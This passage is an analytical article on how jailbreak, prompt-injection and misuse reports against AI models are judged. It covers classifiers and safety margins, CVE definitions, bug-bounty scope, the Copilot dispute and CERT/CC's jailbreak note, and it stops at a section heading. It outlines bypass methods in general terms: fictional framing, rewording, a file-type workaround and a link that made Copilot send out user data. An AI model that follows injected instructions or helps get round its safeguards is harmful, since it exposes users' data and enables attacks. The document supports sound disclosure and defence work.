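# When an AI Jailbreak or Misuse Report Counts: How Security Researchers Judge Findings About AI Models

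## What gets reported, and the questions a report raises

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to what a user types. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through chat websites, coding tools and programming interfaces. A capable model could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon, so its developer tries to stop it from answering certain requests. Outsiders, including professional security researchers, staff of partner companies and hobbyists who post screenshots, test how well the developer has succeeded. When they get an answer that the developer meant to block, they often report a "vulnerability", which in computer security means a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security policy.

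How a report is labeled can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of one such report. The company and the administration gave different accounts of how serious the problem was. Much of the disagreement in such cases arises because people use the same word while answering different questions.

### Safeguards on a deployed model

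A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers use several at once because each one sometimes fails.

The oldest defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb. Developers then add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as harmful. Anthropic trained one family of classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. By Anthropic's own measurement, reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

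Classifiers block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Someone who gets around a block may therefore get nothing dangerous.

Developers monitor conversations after they have taken place. In 2025, Anthropic described how it runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to defeat its defences. Developers also control access, so an answer forbidden to one customer can be permitted to another. Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 in a second version, Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. At first, only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

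A jailbreak, often called a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks are a normal part of the technology. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed six hours to find one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. So knowing that somebody has jailbroken a model is of little use without knowing what the jailbreak unlocked.

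### What a finding consists of

A typical finding consists of the tester's prompts, the model's outputs, and a claim about what they show. The first two are often incomplete. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a problem, they need to know the model, its exact version, the product the tester used to reach it, and the tester's location, since laws differ. Most of the reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

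Such details can change what a finding means. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A screenshot that crops out the notice could make Opus 4.8's answer look like Fable 5's.

Most public disputes, though, start over the claim. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that elaborate prompting had drawn useful information from the model on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny published screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true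 jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. Pliny had offered evidence of what the model wrote, while Anthropic was addressing which defences had failed and how much the text would help anybody.

### Four things that people call AI vulnerabilities

Some reports about AI products have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. For example, a chat service might store each customer's conversations under a number in the web address, and let any customer read a stranger's conversations by changing the number. This is a conventional software flaw that could just as easily occur in an online photo album.

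A prompt injection does involve the model. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and these make it act against its user's interests. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who posts a message on a public forum telling language models to direct their users to a malicious website. The victim is an innocent user who asks an assistant to look something up on that forum and may then receive the attacker's link as if the assistant had recommended it.

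In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's safeguards. In the basic pattern CNAS describes, a model refuses a harmful request, the user wraps the same request in additional text, and the model answers. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them with a single technique, as a prompt called "Do Anything Now" did in ChatGPT's early days. A jailbreak need not involve anyone else's account or data, and any harm comes later, when the user uses the answer.

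These two terms have no settled definitions. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many security teams work from, defines prompt injection much more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term to any case in which "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", and treats jailbreaking as one form of it. Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, but the ranking doesn't show how much of that concern is about hidden instructions and how much is about users who persuade a model to break its rules.

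Finally, misuse is something people do with a model, whether or not the model has a defect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to causing the final damage. Such users can break the developer's rules without a jailbreak, because much security work is dual use (useful for both defence and attack) and a model may properly help with it. A researcher can also demonstrate a jailbreak that no criminal has tried.

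### Where reports go

Software security has had several decades to build institutions for handling findings, and people who report on AI models mostly borrow them.

Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in the company's products. Others accept reports without paying, through a vulnerability disclosure programme. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

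Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own identifier, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and many of these organisations make the affected products.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit FIRST, rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database assigns verbal ratings to these scores, such as "medium" for 4.0 to 6.9. The AI industry has no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks.

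CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, passes information between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies that must fix them. It is most useful when one flaw affects many products. CERT/CC publishes its own notice after 45 days or another agreed period.

Piao and co-authors also recorded which kinds of AI problem the companies' policies accept, which helps show how well these arrangements fit findings about models.

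Flaws that breach an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, were in scope in 91% of mentions. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. These counts are small and stop in August 2025. They also don't rule out separate channels, such as the programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that Anthropic opened in mid-2026 on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Still, Piao and colleagues quote a reason for excluding jailbreaks that Google gives and many security engineers would share, which is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

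### Five separate questions

Public arguments about a finding tend to merge five questions:

1. Did it happen as described?
2. Did it get past a safeguard?
3. Is it a vulnerability?
4. How serious is it?
5. Who should be told?

CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process with a similar division of labour. Officials would take in a report, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and only then decide on disclosure. An invented case shows why this order helps. A tester named Maria asks a model to search widely used logging software for security flaws. The model has a classifier that blocks such requests, and it blocks hers. She rewords the request, the model names a flaw, and she announces a "critical AI vulnerability".

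The developer enters Maria's prompts into the same version of the model and gets the same answer in eight out of ten tries. An engineer confirms that the flaw in the logging software is real and not made up by the model, so Maria's account is accurate. Attempts to reproduce a problem can easily fail, because models' answers vary partly by chance. Piao and colleagues found five companies that exclude some AI problems because nobody can reliably reproduce them.

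Maria also got past a safeguard, because the classifier had blocked the plain version of her request. If the plain version had worked, she would only have used the product as its developer allowed, no matter how alarming the answer looked in a screenshot.

The third question poses a problem for Maria's claim. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or a set of conditions that allows the violation of a security policy. Behaviour should not count unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker greater access. Maria read nobody else's data and the service kept running, so on a strict reading she has found no vulnerability in the model. She could answer that the classifier enforces a security policy and that she violated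 it. Longpre and colleagues would avoid this argument by calling her finding a "flaw", their broader term that also covers violations of safety policy.

Severity depends on facts outside the conversation, so a finding can be urgent even if it fails the test for a vulnerability. A model gives attackers nothing new by finding a flaw that has been public for years and that every scanning tool detects. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have given attackers something no other tool could, but a model that does the same today gets the lowest severity rating.

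Whom Maria should tell also depends on whether the flaw is new. If it is old, only the model's developer needs to know, since they may want to adjust the classifier. She should report a new flaw first to the maintainers of the logging software, who can repair it, and CERT/CC could help them reach the many companies whose products contain it. Her rewording may also work on models from other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so she would probably have to write to each developer herself.

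## When an unwanted output counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, one about harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability and the other about violations of a security policy. Engineers have long applied this definition to databases and web servers, but it is harder to apply to a model that has written something its developer didn't want.

Suppose a user coaxes a chatbot into drafting a convincing phishing email. The user has seen only data they were entitled to see, so confidentiality is intact. Nobody has changed the model, users' accounts, or any other software or data without permission, so integrity is intact too. The service is still running, so availability hasn't suffered. If integrity also covered the model's intended behaviour, a chatbot that gave the wrong date for a battle would have a security flaw. Most of the argument about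 jailbreaks is therefore about whether the user has violated a security policy.

An unwanted output can still be one step in an attack that clearly harms confidentiality. Microsoft (2025) separates the manipulated output from its consequences when explaining its defences against indirect prompt injection. An attacker can change what a model writes in many ways, and only some of them have a security impact. One widely reported kind of attack is a security problem because the model collects the user's private data, such as earlier conversations, and sends it to the attacker.

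### The case against

People who deny that a jailbreak is a vulnerability usually rely on some mix of three premises:

1. A jailbreak crosses no security boundary, because the user reaches nothing except text that the model writes for them.
2. It affects only the person who made the request.
3. It has no discrete patch, so the developer cannot repair it as it would repair a software bug.

Companies rarely state the whole argument, but parts of it appear in their reporting policies. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons AI companies give for refusing reports about all kinds of AI problems, including jailbreaks. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour, and only two said they couldn't patch the problem.

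A security boundary is the line between what a user is and is not permitted to reach. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sets one for its Copilot coding agent, an AI system that edits the code in a project's repository. Under its bounty rules as of April 2026, a report should demonstrate that the agent got beyond its assigned repository, or that its changes took effect without passing a required review. GitHub lists prompt injection among the ineligible submissions. Such a rule is useful because engineers can check whether the agent left its repository, even if they would disagree about whether a paragraph of text is dangerous.

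The claim that only the requester is affected is true of data but not of harm, since a person who gets working malware from a model will presumably use it on somebody else. The usual answer is that many products can help people harm others. Piao and colleagues give the example of spell-checkers, which correct the grammar of abusive messages without anybody expecting their makers to prevent it. But a spell-checker adds very little to an abusive message, while developers install safeguards because they think a model might supply knowledge or labour that an attacker lacks. Developers have also told the public that their models have safeguards, which makers of spell-checkers have had no reason to do.

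Software security takes some flaws seriously even when they don't affect other customers. If a user of a free service could unlock its paid features by editing a web request, most companies would call that an authorisation flaw and fix it. Harm to other people's accounts is a good guide to a report's urgency, but the CVE definition doesn't require it.

The lack of a patch is also no reason to deny that a weakness exists, because the CVE definition doesn't mention whether anyone can repair it. In conventional software, a programmer can often find the faulty lines, correct them and release a version on which the attack fails. A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that it learned in training. A developer who trains it to refuse one phrasing may leave many others that work. OpenAI has kept such problems out of its bug bounty partly because they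 "cannot be fixed directly", as quoted by Piao and colleagues. That is a sensible reason for sending the report to a different team or for not paying by the bug.

This leaves the boundary as the premise that carries most of the weight.

### A safeguard as a security policy

The opposing argument starts from the second part of the CVE definition. When a developer announces that its model will not help ordinary users write malware and installs a classifier to enforce the rule, it sets a security policy, because it decides who may get what from its system. A user who gets the malware anyway has violated that policy by exploiting a weakness in the classifier. On this view, the weakness is a vulnerability even if nobody's data leaked.

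According to Piao and colleagues, the policies of Anthropic and the software company Atlassian describe jailbreaking as getting around a model's "built-in security measures", which fits this argument. The argument is most persuasive when a developer gives some customers answers that it withholds from others, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 into doing work that Anthropic reserves for approved Mythos 5 customers has gained a permission that Anthropic did not grant them, much as if they had unlocked a free service's paid features without paying.

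However, many of the rules that developers impose on models have nothing to do with security. A company may forbid its chatbot to swear, discuss competitors or give medical advice in order to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. The passage about "security measures" also refers to "ethical guidelines". If breaking any of these rules counted as a vulnerability, the CVE catalogue would fill up with entries for things like swearing.

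Because of the safety margin, a user can bypass the classifier and get an answer that the developer never thought dangerous. This violates the policy if the policy forbids whatever the classifier blocks, but not if the policy is that the model must not help with attacks and the classifier is only a rough means of enforcing it. The second description is closer to how developers explain their own margins, so a reporter who relies on the policy argument should have to show that the answer itself was forbidden, not just that a block failed.

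The CVE rules also require a security impact, such as greater access for an attacker. If a developer gives an answer only to customers it has approved, an attacker who obtains that answer has arguably gained a kind of access. This is much less plausible when the developer withholds the answer from everyone for reasons of taste.

The policy argument therefore works only for a fairly small group of jailbreaks, in which a developer has published a security rule, built something to enforce it, and still failed to stop an answer that the rule forbids. The definition does not support calling other jailbreaks vulnerabilities. However, many product makers assign the CVE identifiers for their own products, so the company that wrote the policy often decides whether someone has violated it.

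### The Copilot dispute of January 2026

Microsoft was in that position when John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported problems in Copilot, its AI assistant. The security news site BleepingComputer covered the disagreement on 6 January 2026, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News summarised its article together with Microsoft's reply. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*, a company blog post that retells the story in English, lists what Russell said he had found:

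- direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed Copilot's system prompt
- a way around the restrictions on which types of file a user may upload
- the ability to run commands inside the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses

Russell counted these as four vulnerabilities. Microsoft closed his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the personal blog HackingPassion.

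In the statement that Mynavi News translated, Microsoft said it had assessed the reports against its published criteria and found them out of scope. It said a report can fail if nobody has crossed a security boundary, if the effects stay within the submitter's own environment, or if the information obtained is low-privilege information that Microsoft does not regard as a vulnerability.

These grounds came from Microsoft's existing rules. Microsoft rates reports against "bug bars", published lists of the severity it assigns to each type of flaw. Its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) had already told researchers that it would use them to judge reports on its consumer Copilot products. The Copilot bounty rules online in December 2025 excluded prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, as well as leaks of the system prompt. This shows that Microsoft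 was consistent, but not that the rules draw the line in the right place. Russell's findings test them to different degrees.

Microsoft's position on system prompts is reasonable. TecnetOne reports OWASP's view that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The risk comes from what the prompt contains or does, such as when a developer puts a password in it or relies on it to keep users away from restricted functions. OWASP also points out that people can work out many of a model's hidden rules by talking to it.

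Russell's commands are a similar case. They ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without damaging anything outside it. Running commands there may be surprising, but it doesn't cross the boundary between the sandbox and other systems. Piao and colleagues found that some companies accept reports of AI problems that could let someone break out of a sandbox, and Russell's finding would have been much more serious if he had broken out of his.

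The upload restriction is harder for Microsoft to dismiss. Copilot refuses certain file types, for security reasons according to TecnetOne. Russell converted a forbidden file into plain text, uploaded the text and rebuilt the file inside his session. He therefore bypassed a restriction that had a security purpose, which is roughly the policy argument. Microsoft would have to answer that a forbidden file does no damage inside the user's own session. That may well be right, but it depends on what Copilot can do with the file once it is there.

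Practitioners disagreed about whether Microsoft was right, and also about how to classify and report the findings. According to Mynavi News, another researcher agreed with Russell that the upload bypass was a vulnerability. Others also considered it a vulnerability, but simply one of poor input validation, meaning that the software failed to check properly what the user gave it. They did not think it made sense to report such cases one at a time and demand a fix for each. According to TecnetOne, a different group regarded the prompt injections as a known limitation of language models, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

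Russell answered the last group by trying the same methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused them. If one company's product resists an attack, it isn't quite right to call the weakness inherent in the technology. But this doesn't answer Microsoft's main point, because a competitor's better defences don't show that Microsoft's customers are exposed to anyone.

Microsoft did accept some other Copilot flaws, unlike the issues Russell reported. One is described in a CVE record reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The record classifies the cause as improper validation of input, the same broad kind of mistake that some researchers saw in the upload bypass. But this flaw, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, according to Microsoft's description.

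TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes an even closer comparison. Researchers at the security firm Varonis asked Copilot about its defences and learned from the explanations it gave when it refused, much as people do when developing jailbreaks. They created a link that made Copilot carry out an attacker's instructions as soon as a victim clicked on it. An attacker could obtain what the victim had told Copilot, as well as material from any email account or online storage the victim had connected. Varonis notified Microsoft in December 2025, weeks before the argument over Russell's reports became public. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and fixed it.

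Microsoft was evidently willing to treat a flaw as a vulnerability even when the attack consisted largely of persuading a model, but it required the attack to have a victim.

### A vulnerability note about jailbreaks

Not every institution in software security applies that test. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a formal vulnerability note about jailbreaks alone, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It describes two techniques that worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. One used a fictional scenario and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The other, which had the model discuss how it should not answer a request, affected seven.

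CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own" and did not claim that anyone had lost data, but it warned that people could use them to get instructions about weapons, drugs, phishing and malware. It was more concerned that the same technique worked on so many products, which it took as a sign of a systemic weakness. This is an unusual reason for a vulnerability note, but a practical one, because a researcher who finds a flaw shared by eight companies needs somebody to tell all eight, whether or not the flaw is called a vulnerability.

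CERT/CC published a reply from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The example DeepSeek had received apparently included what looked like a system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

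DeepSeek was right to check whether the supposed secrets were real, because a leak could have met the first part of the CVE definition only if it exposed genuine confidential material. But DeepSeek conceded in its reply that the model's restrictions had failed. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", even though the same note lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The label makes sense only if it means DeepSeek did not accept the problem as a vulnerability. A customer who saw only the status could easily think the jailbreak had failed on DeepSeek's model.

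The note is also a poor guide to what the other companies thought. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it also recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X. The note is some evidence that companies can act against a particular jailbreak once they know about it, but it doesn't show which companies did so or whether the changes lasted.

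### How common each view is among companies

The Copilot case and the CERT/CC note show how individual organisations reason, while Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies. They took the companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's rules on reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty policies to just a contact address. Forty-eight companies explicitly mentioned AI-related problems. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed.

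The study puts the companies into three groups. It calls 46 (17%) proactive because they explain how to report AI problems. Another 115 (44%) are silent, meaning they accept security reports but have not updated their rules for AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are restrictive.

These names can be misleading. Of the 103 restrictive companies, 96 have no channel for vulnerability reports of any kind, and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. Some proactive companies, including Google and OpenAI, don't accept jailbreaks. A company that is silent about AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI-specific rules but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

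The researchers also counted how often the policies place each kind of problem in or out of scope. The percentages below are shares of those mentions, not of all 264 companies.

| Kind of problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
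| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Three companies accept jailbreak reports, which is 27% of the 11 that mention jailbreaks but about 1% of the full sample. Neither figure is the share of AI companies that would act on a report, because the first leaves out companies that have taken no position and the second counts them as refusing. The study estimates that 5% of the full sample accept reports of harmful content more broadly, including discrimination and misinformation.

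The pattern in the table supports the boundary view as a description of what companies do. They nearly always accept a problem that their policy defines by the security goal an attacker defeats, such as keeping data private. They are much less consistent when the policy names a technique or describes an offensive result. Some of this difference may come from the labels, however. A prompt injection that exposes a customer's files could go under "prompt injection" in one policy and "access to data" in another, so two rows may cover the same flaw.

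In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model by sending it many questions from their own account, without touching another user's data. Companies still accept reports of it, probably because their intellectual property is at stake, as the researchers suggest. Model extraction fits the CVE definition because the model's inner workings are confidential. But it also shows that an attack confined to the attacker's own session can matter a good deal to a company if it harms the company itself.

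Public complaints about AI are quite different from the reports that companies accept. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41%. The database relies heavily on press reports and favours newsworthy events, so this figure does not measure how often each harm occurs. But it suggests that company security teams will often treat complaints from people harmed by a model's output as out of scope.

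### Whether the lack of a lasting fix justifies exclusion

Google has defended excluding jailbreaks from its vulnerability programmes at more length than most. It argues, in line with the boundary view, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. It also argues that vulnerability programmes are the wrong place for such problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs people to the feedback tools in its products instead.

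That quotation comes from critics of the policy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and that a company can usually deploy a fix once it learns of a jailbreak. Both have a stake in this. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and would benefit if developers took outside findings more seriously.

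Some of their own evidence supports Google's position. They mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. If there are that many, a developer who blocks one class still has others to deal with, and Google is right that the underlying problem will take a long time to solve.

Google confuses a fix for jailbreaks in general with a fix for one of them. Reports can still be useful before a general fix exists. Email providers have never stopped spam for good, but they still want to know which messages get through their filters. A safety classifier is also a filter, and a developer can retrain it on a technique that people are using this week while its researchers work on something better.

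The argument is stronger as an objection to bounties. A company that paid for every jailbreak could end up paying indefinitely for small variations on the same trick. But it could avoid this by paying only for universal jailbreaks, or by accepting reports without paying for them.

Anthropic chose the second option in mid-2026, when it opened its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but doubt that principle explains its scope. Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons remains much more restricted, including in what researchers may publish, though these weapons are no less dangerous. They think the difference comes from outside pressure on Anthropic after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. If they are right, a company's list of accepted problems partly reflects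 what it has recently been criticised for, and it would be a mistake to treat the list as a considered view of what a vulnerability is.

Other large companies have moved less. At some point between December 2025 and May 2026, Microsoft replaced its two-grade scale for paying for Copilot reports with a three-grade one. The lowest-graded reports of the most severe input-validation flaws now earn $2,000 instead of $800, but the change doesn't make a jailbreak count as a vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they had.

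## When getting past a safeguard counts as a jailbreak

A company that accepts jailbreak reports has to decide which ones describe an actual jailbreak. Nearly everyone agrees that a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, but people disagree about which safeguards have to fail and whether the resulting answer has to be dangerous.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The broadest definition covers any method that gets a model to produce something its developer meant to restrict, even if the method works only occasionally. An unsigned news article in Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, attributes this definition to security researchers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) apparently had a similar definition in mind when he wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed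 within days".

According to the same article, developers typically require a complete and reliable bypass of all safety filters. This is stricter than what developers have published. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards" and recognises a minor kind that unlocks nothing dangerous.

OpenAI adds harm to the definition. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in April, defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to circumvent "safety guardrails" and elicit harmful assistance. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, replaces "safety guardrails" with "model refusal training" because the test it describes leaves out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in normal use. OpenAI also changed the scoring. It marked GPT-5.5 down for answers that broke its safety policies, but it marks GPT-5.6 down for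 answers that meaningfully facilitate harm, so a forbidden but harmless answer would have counted only against GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's paid bounty programmes use the strictest definitions. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a tester could earn $25,000 with a single prompt that made the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, still focused on universal jailbreaks.

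This focus has a practical reason. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will spend far more and get worse results than one who can reuse the same trick. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) likewise describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe people can use to consistently get harmful, accurate information.

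This is a good reason to deal with universal jailbreaks first, but it doesn't show that narrower ones aren't jailbreaks. OpenAI calls them "task specific jailbreaks" and says only that it is less concerned about them.

### How the safety margin works

Much of the disagreement about harmless jailbreaks comes from the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works.

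Suppose a classifier gives every request a score from 0 to 100 according to how likely it is to be harmful. The developer first blocks everything above 60. But classifiers make mistakes, and a harmful request that scores 55 gets through, so the developer lowers the limit to 30. This blocks the harmful request, but it also blocks a student's innocent question that scores 40. Requests that score between 30 and 60 are now in the safety margin, and only requests that look clearly safe get an answer.

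The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose someone finds a way of rewording requests that lowers every score by 20 points. The student's harmless question drops from 40 to 20 and gets through, but a request for ransomware drops from 90 to 70, and the classifier still blocks it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but accepted this so it could make the model's other capabilities widely available.

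The size of the margin changes over time. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier that blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. It later changed Fable 5's biology classifiers to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. So a question that needed a jailbreak one month may not need one a few months later.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three classes:

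- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies within the safety margin or is at most ambiguous. It doesn't reach the core behaviour that Anthropic wants to block.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do so little with them.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour.

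Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then looked minor, and that nobody had found a universal one. This was the company's judgement of its own product. It covers only the three weeks after launch, and the model was offline for most of that time.

The classes depend on how harmful the unlocked behaviour is, which separates minor jailbreaks from the rest, and on how much harmful behaviour the jailbreak unlocks, which separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. A trick that got a model to answer every question in the margin and none beyond it would work very widely but still be a minor jailbreak.

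A "universal" jailbreak also may not work on every subject. CNAS uses the word for jailbreaks that work across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains such as hacking and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses it for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's biology bounty uses it for a jailbreak that gets five answers on one subject. Readers told that a model has a universal jailbreak should therefore ask which subjects it covers.

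### Four categories of cyber use

Applying these classes requires knowing which requests a developer considers harmful. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list for cybersecurity, divided into four categories.

| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all requests |
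| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses); developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
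| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow, although the classifier will block some by mistake |

The prohibited category includes some legitimate work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but it prohibits such requests because attackers would gain much more from the model's help than defenders would.

Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who has authorised the work. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same sentence, and a classifier that reads only the conversation has little way to tell them apart.

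Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. This distinction makes sense as a measure of danger, but it is hard for a classifier to apply because the classifier often has to judge a request before anyone knows what the model will find. A request can also go from high-risk to low-risk without any change to Fable 5, because a competitor releases a model that finds the same flaws.

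In *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can neatly separate defence from attack. He argues that a model asked to secure code does much of the same work it would do to help someone attack it. If he is right, a developer who wants to allow the defensive work must accept some risk that attackers will use it too.

### When a bypass is harmless

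Maria, the hypothetical tester who got past a classifier, may not have created any danger. If ordinary scanning tools can find the flaw that the model named for her, her request was low-risk dual use under Anthropic's categories. The classifier is designed to block such requests, but answering hers puts nobody at greater risk. Her report of a jailbreak would then be accurate, and so would the developer's reply that the model did nothing dangerous.

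A rewording that gets a harmless request past the classifier is still worth investigating, because it may also work on a harmful one. Nobody can tell from the harmless answer alone, so the developer needs to try the same technique on requests from the prohibited category. If the classifier blocks all of those, the safety margin worked as intended.

One could object that this lets a developer judge its own failures, since the developer decides how wide the margin is and a wider margin makes more bypasses count as minor. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because it put the Amazon finding that led to the export controls in the harmless category. Publishing the list of categories helps because outsiders can now check a request against it, which they couldn't do during the arguments of early June, before the detailed list was public.

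Maria's finding seems best described as a minor jailbreak, because a control failed but she has not shown that the failure is dangerous.

### The dispute over Pliny's claim

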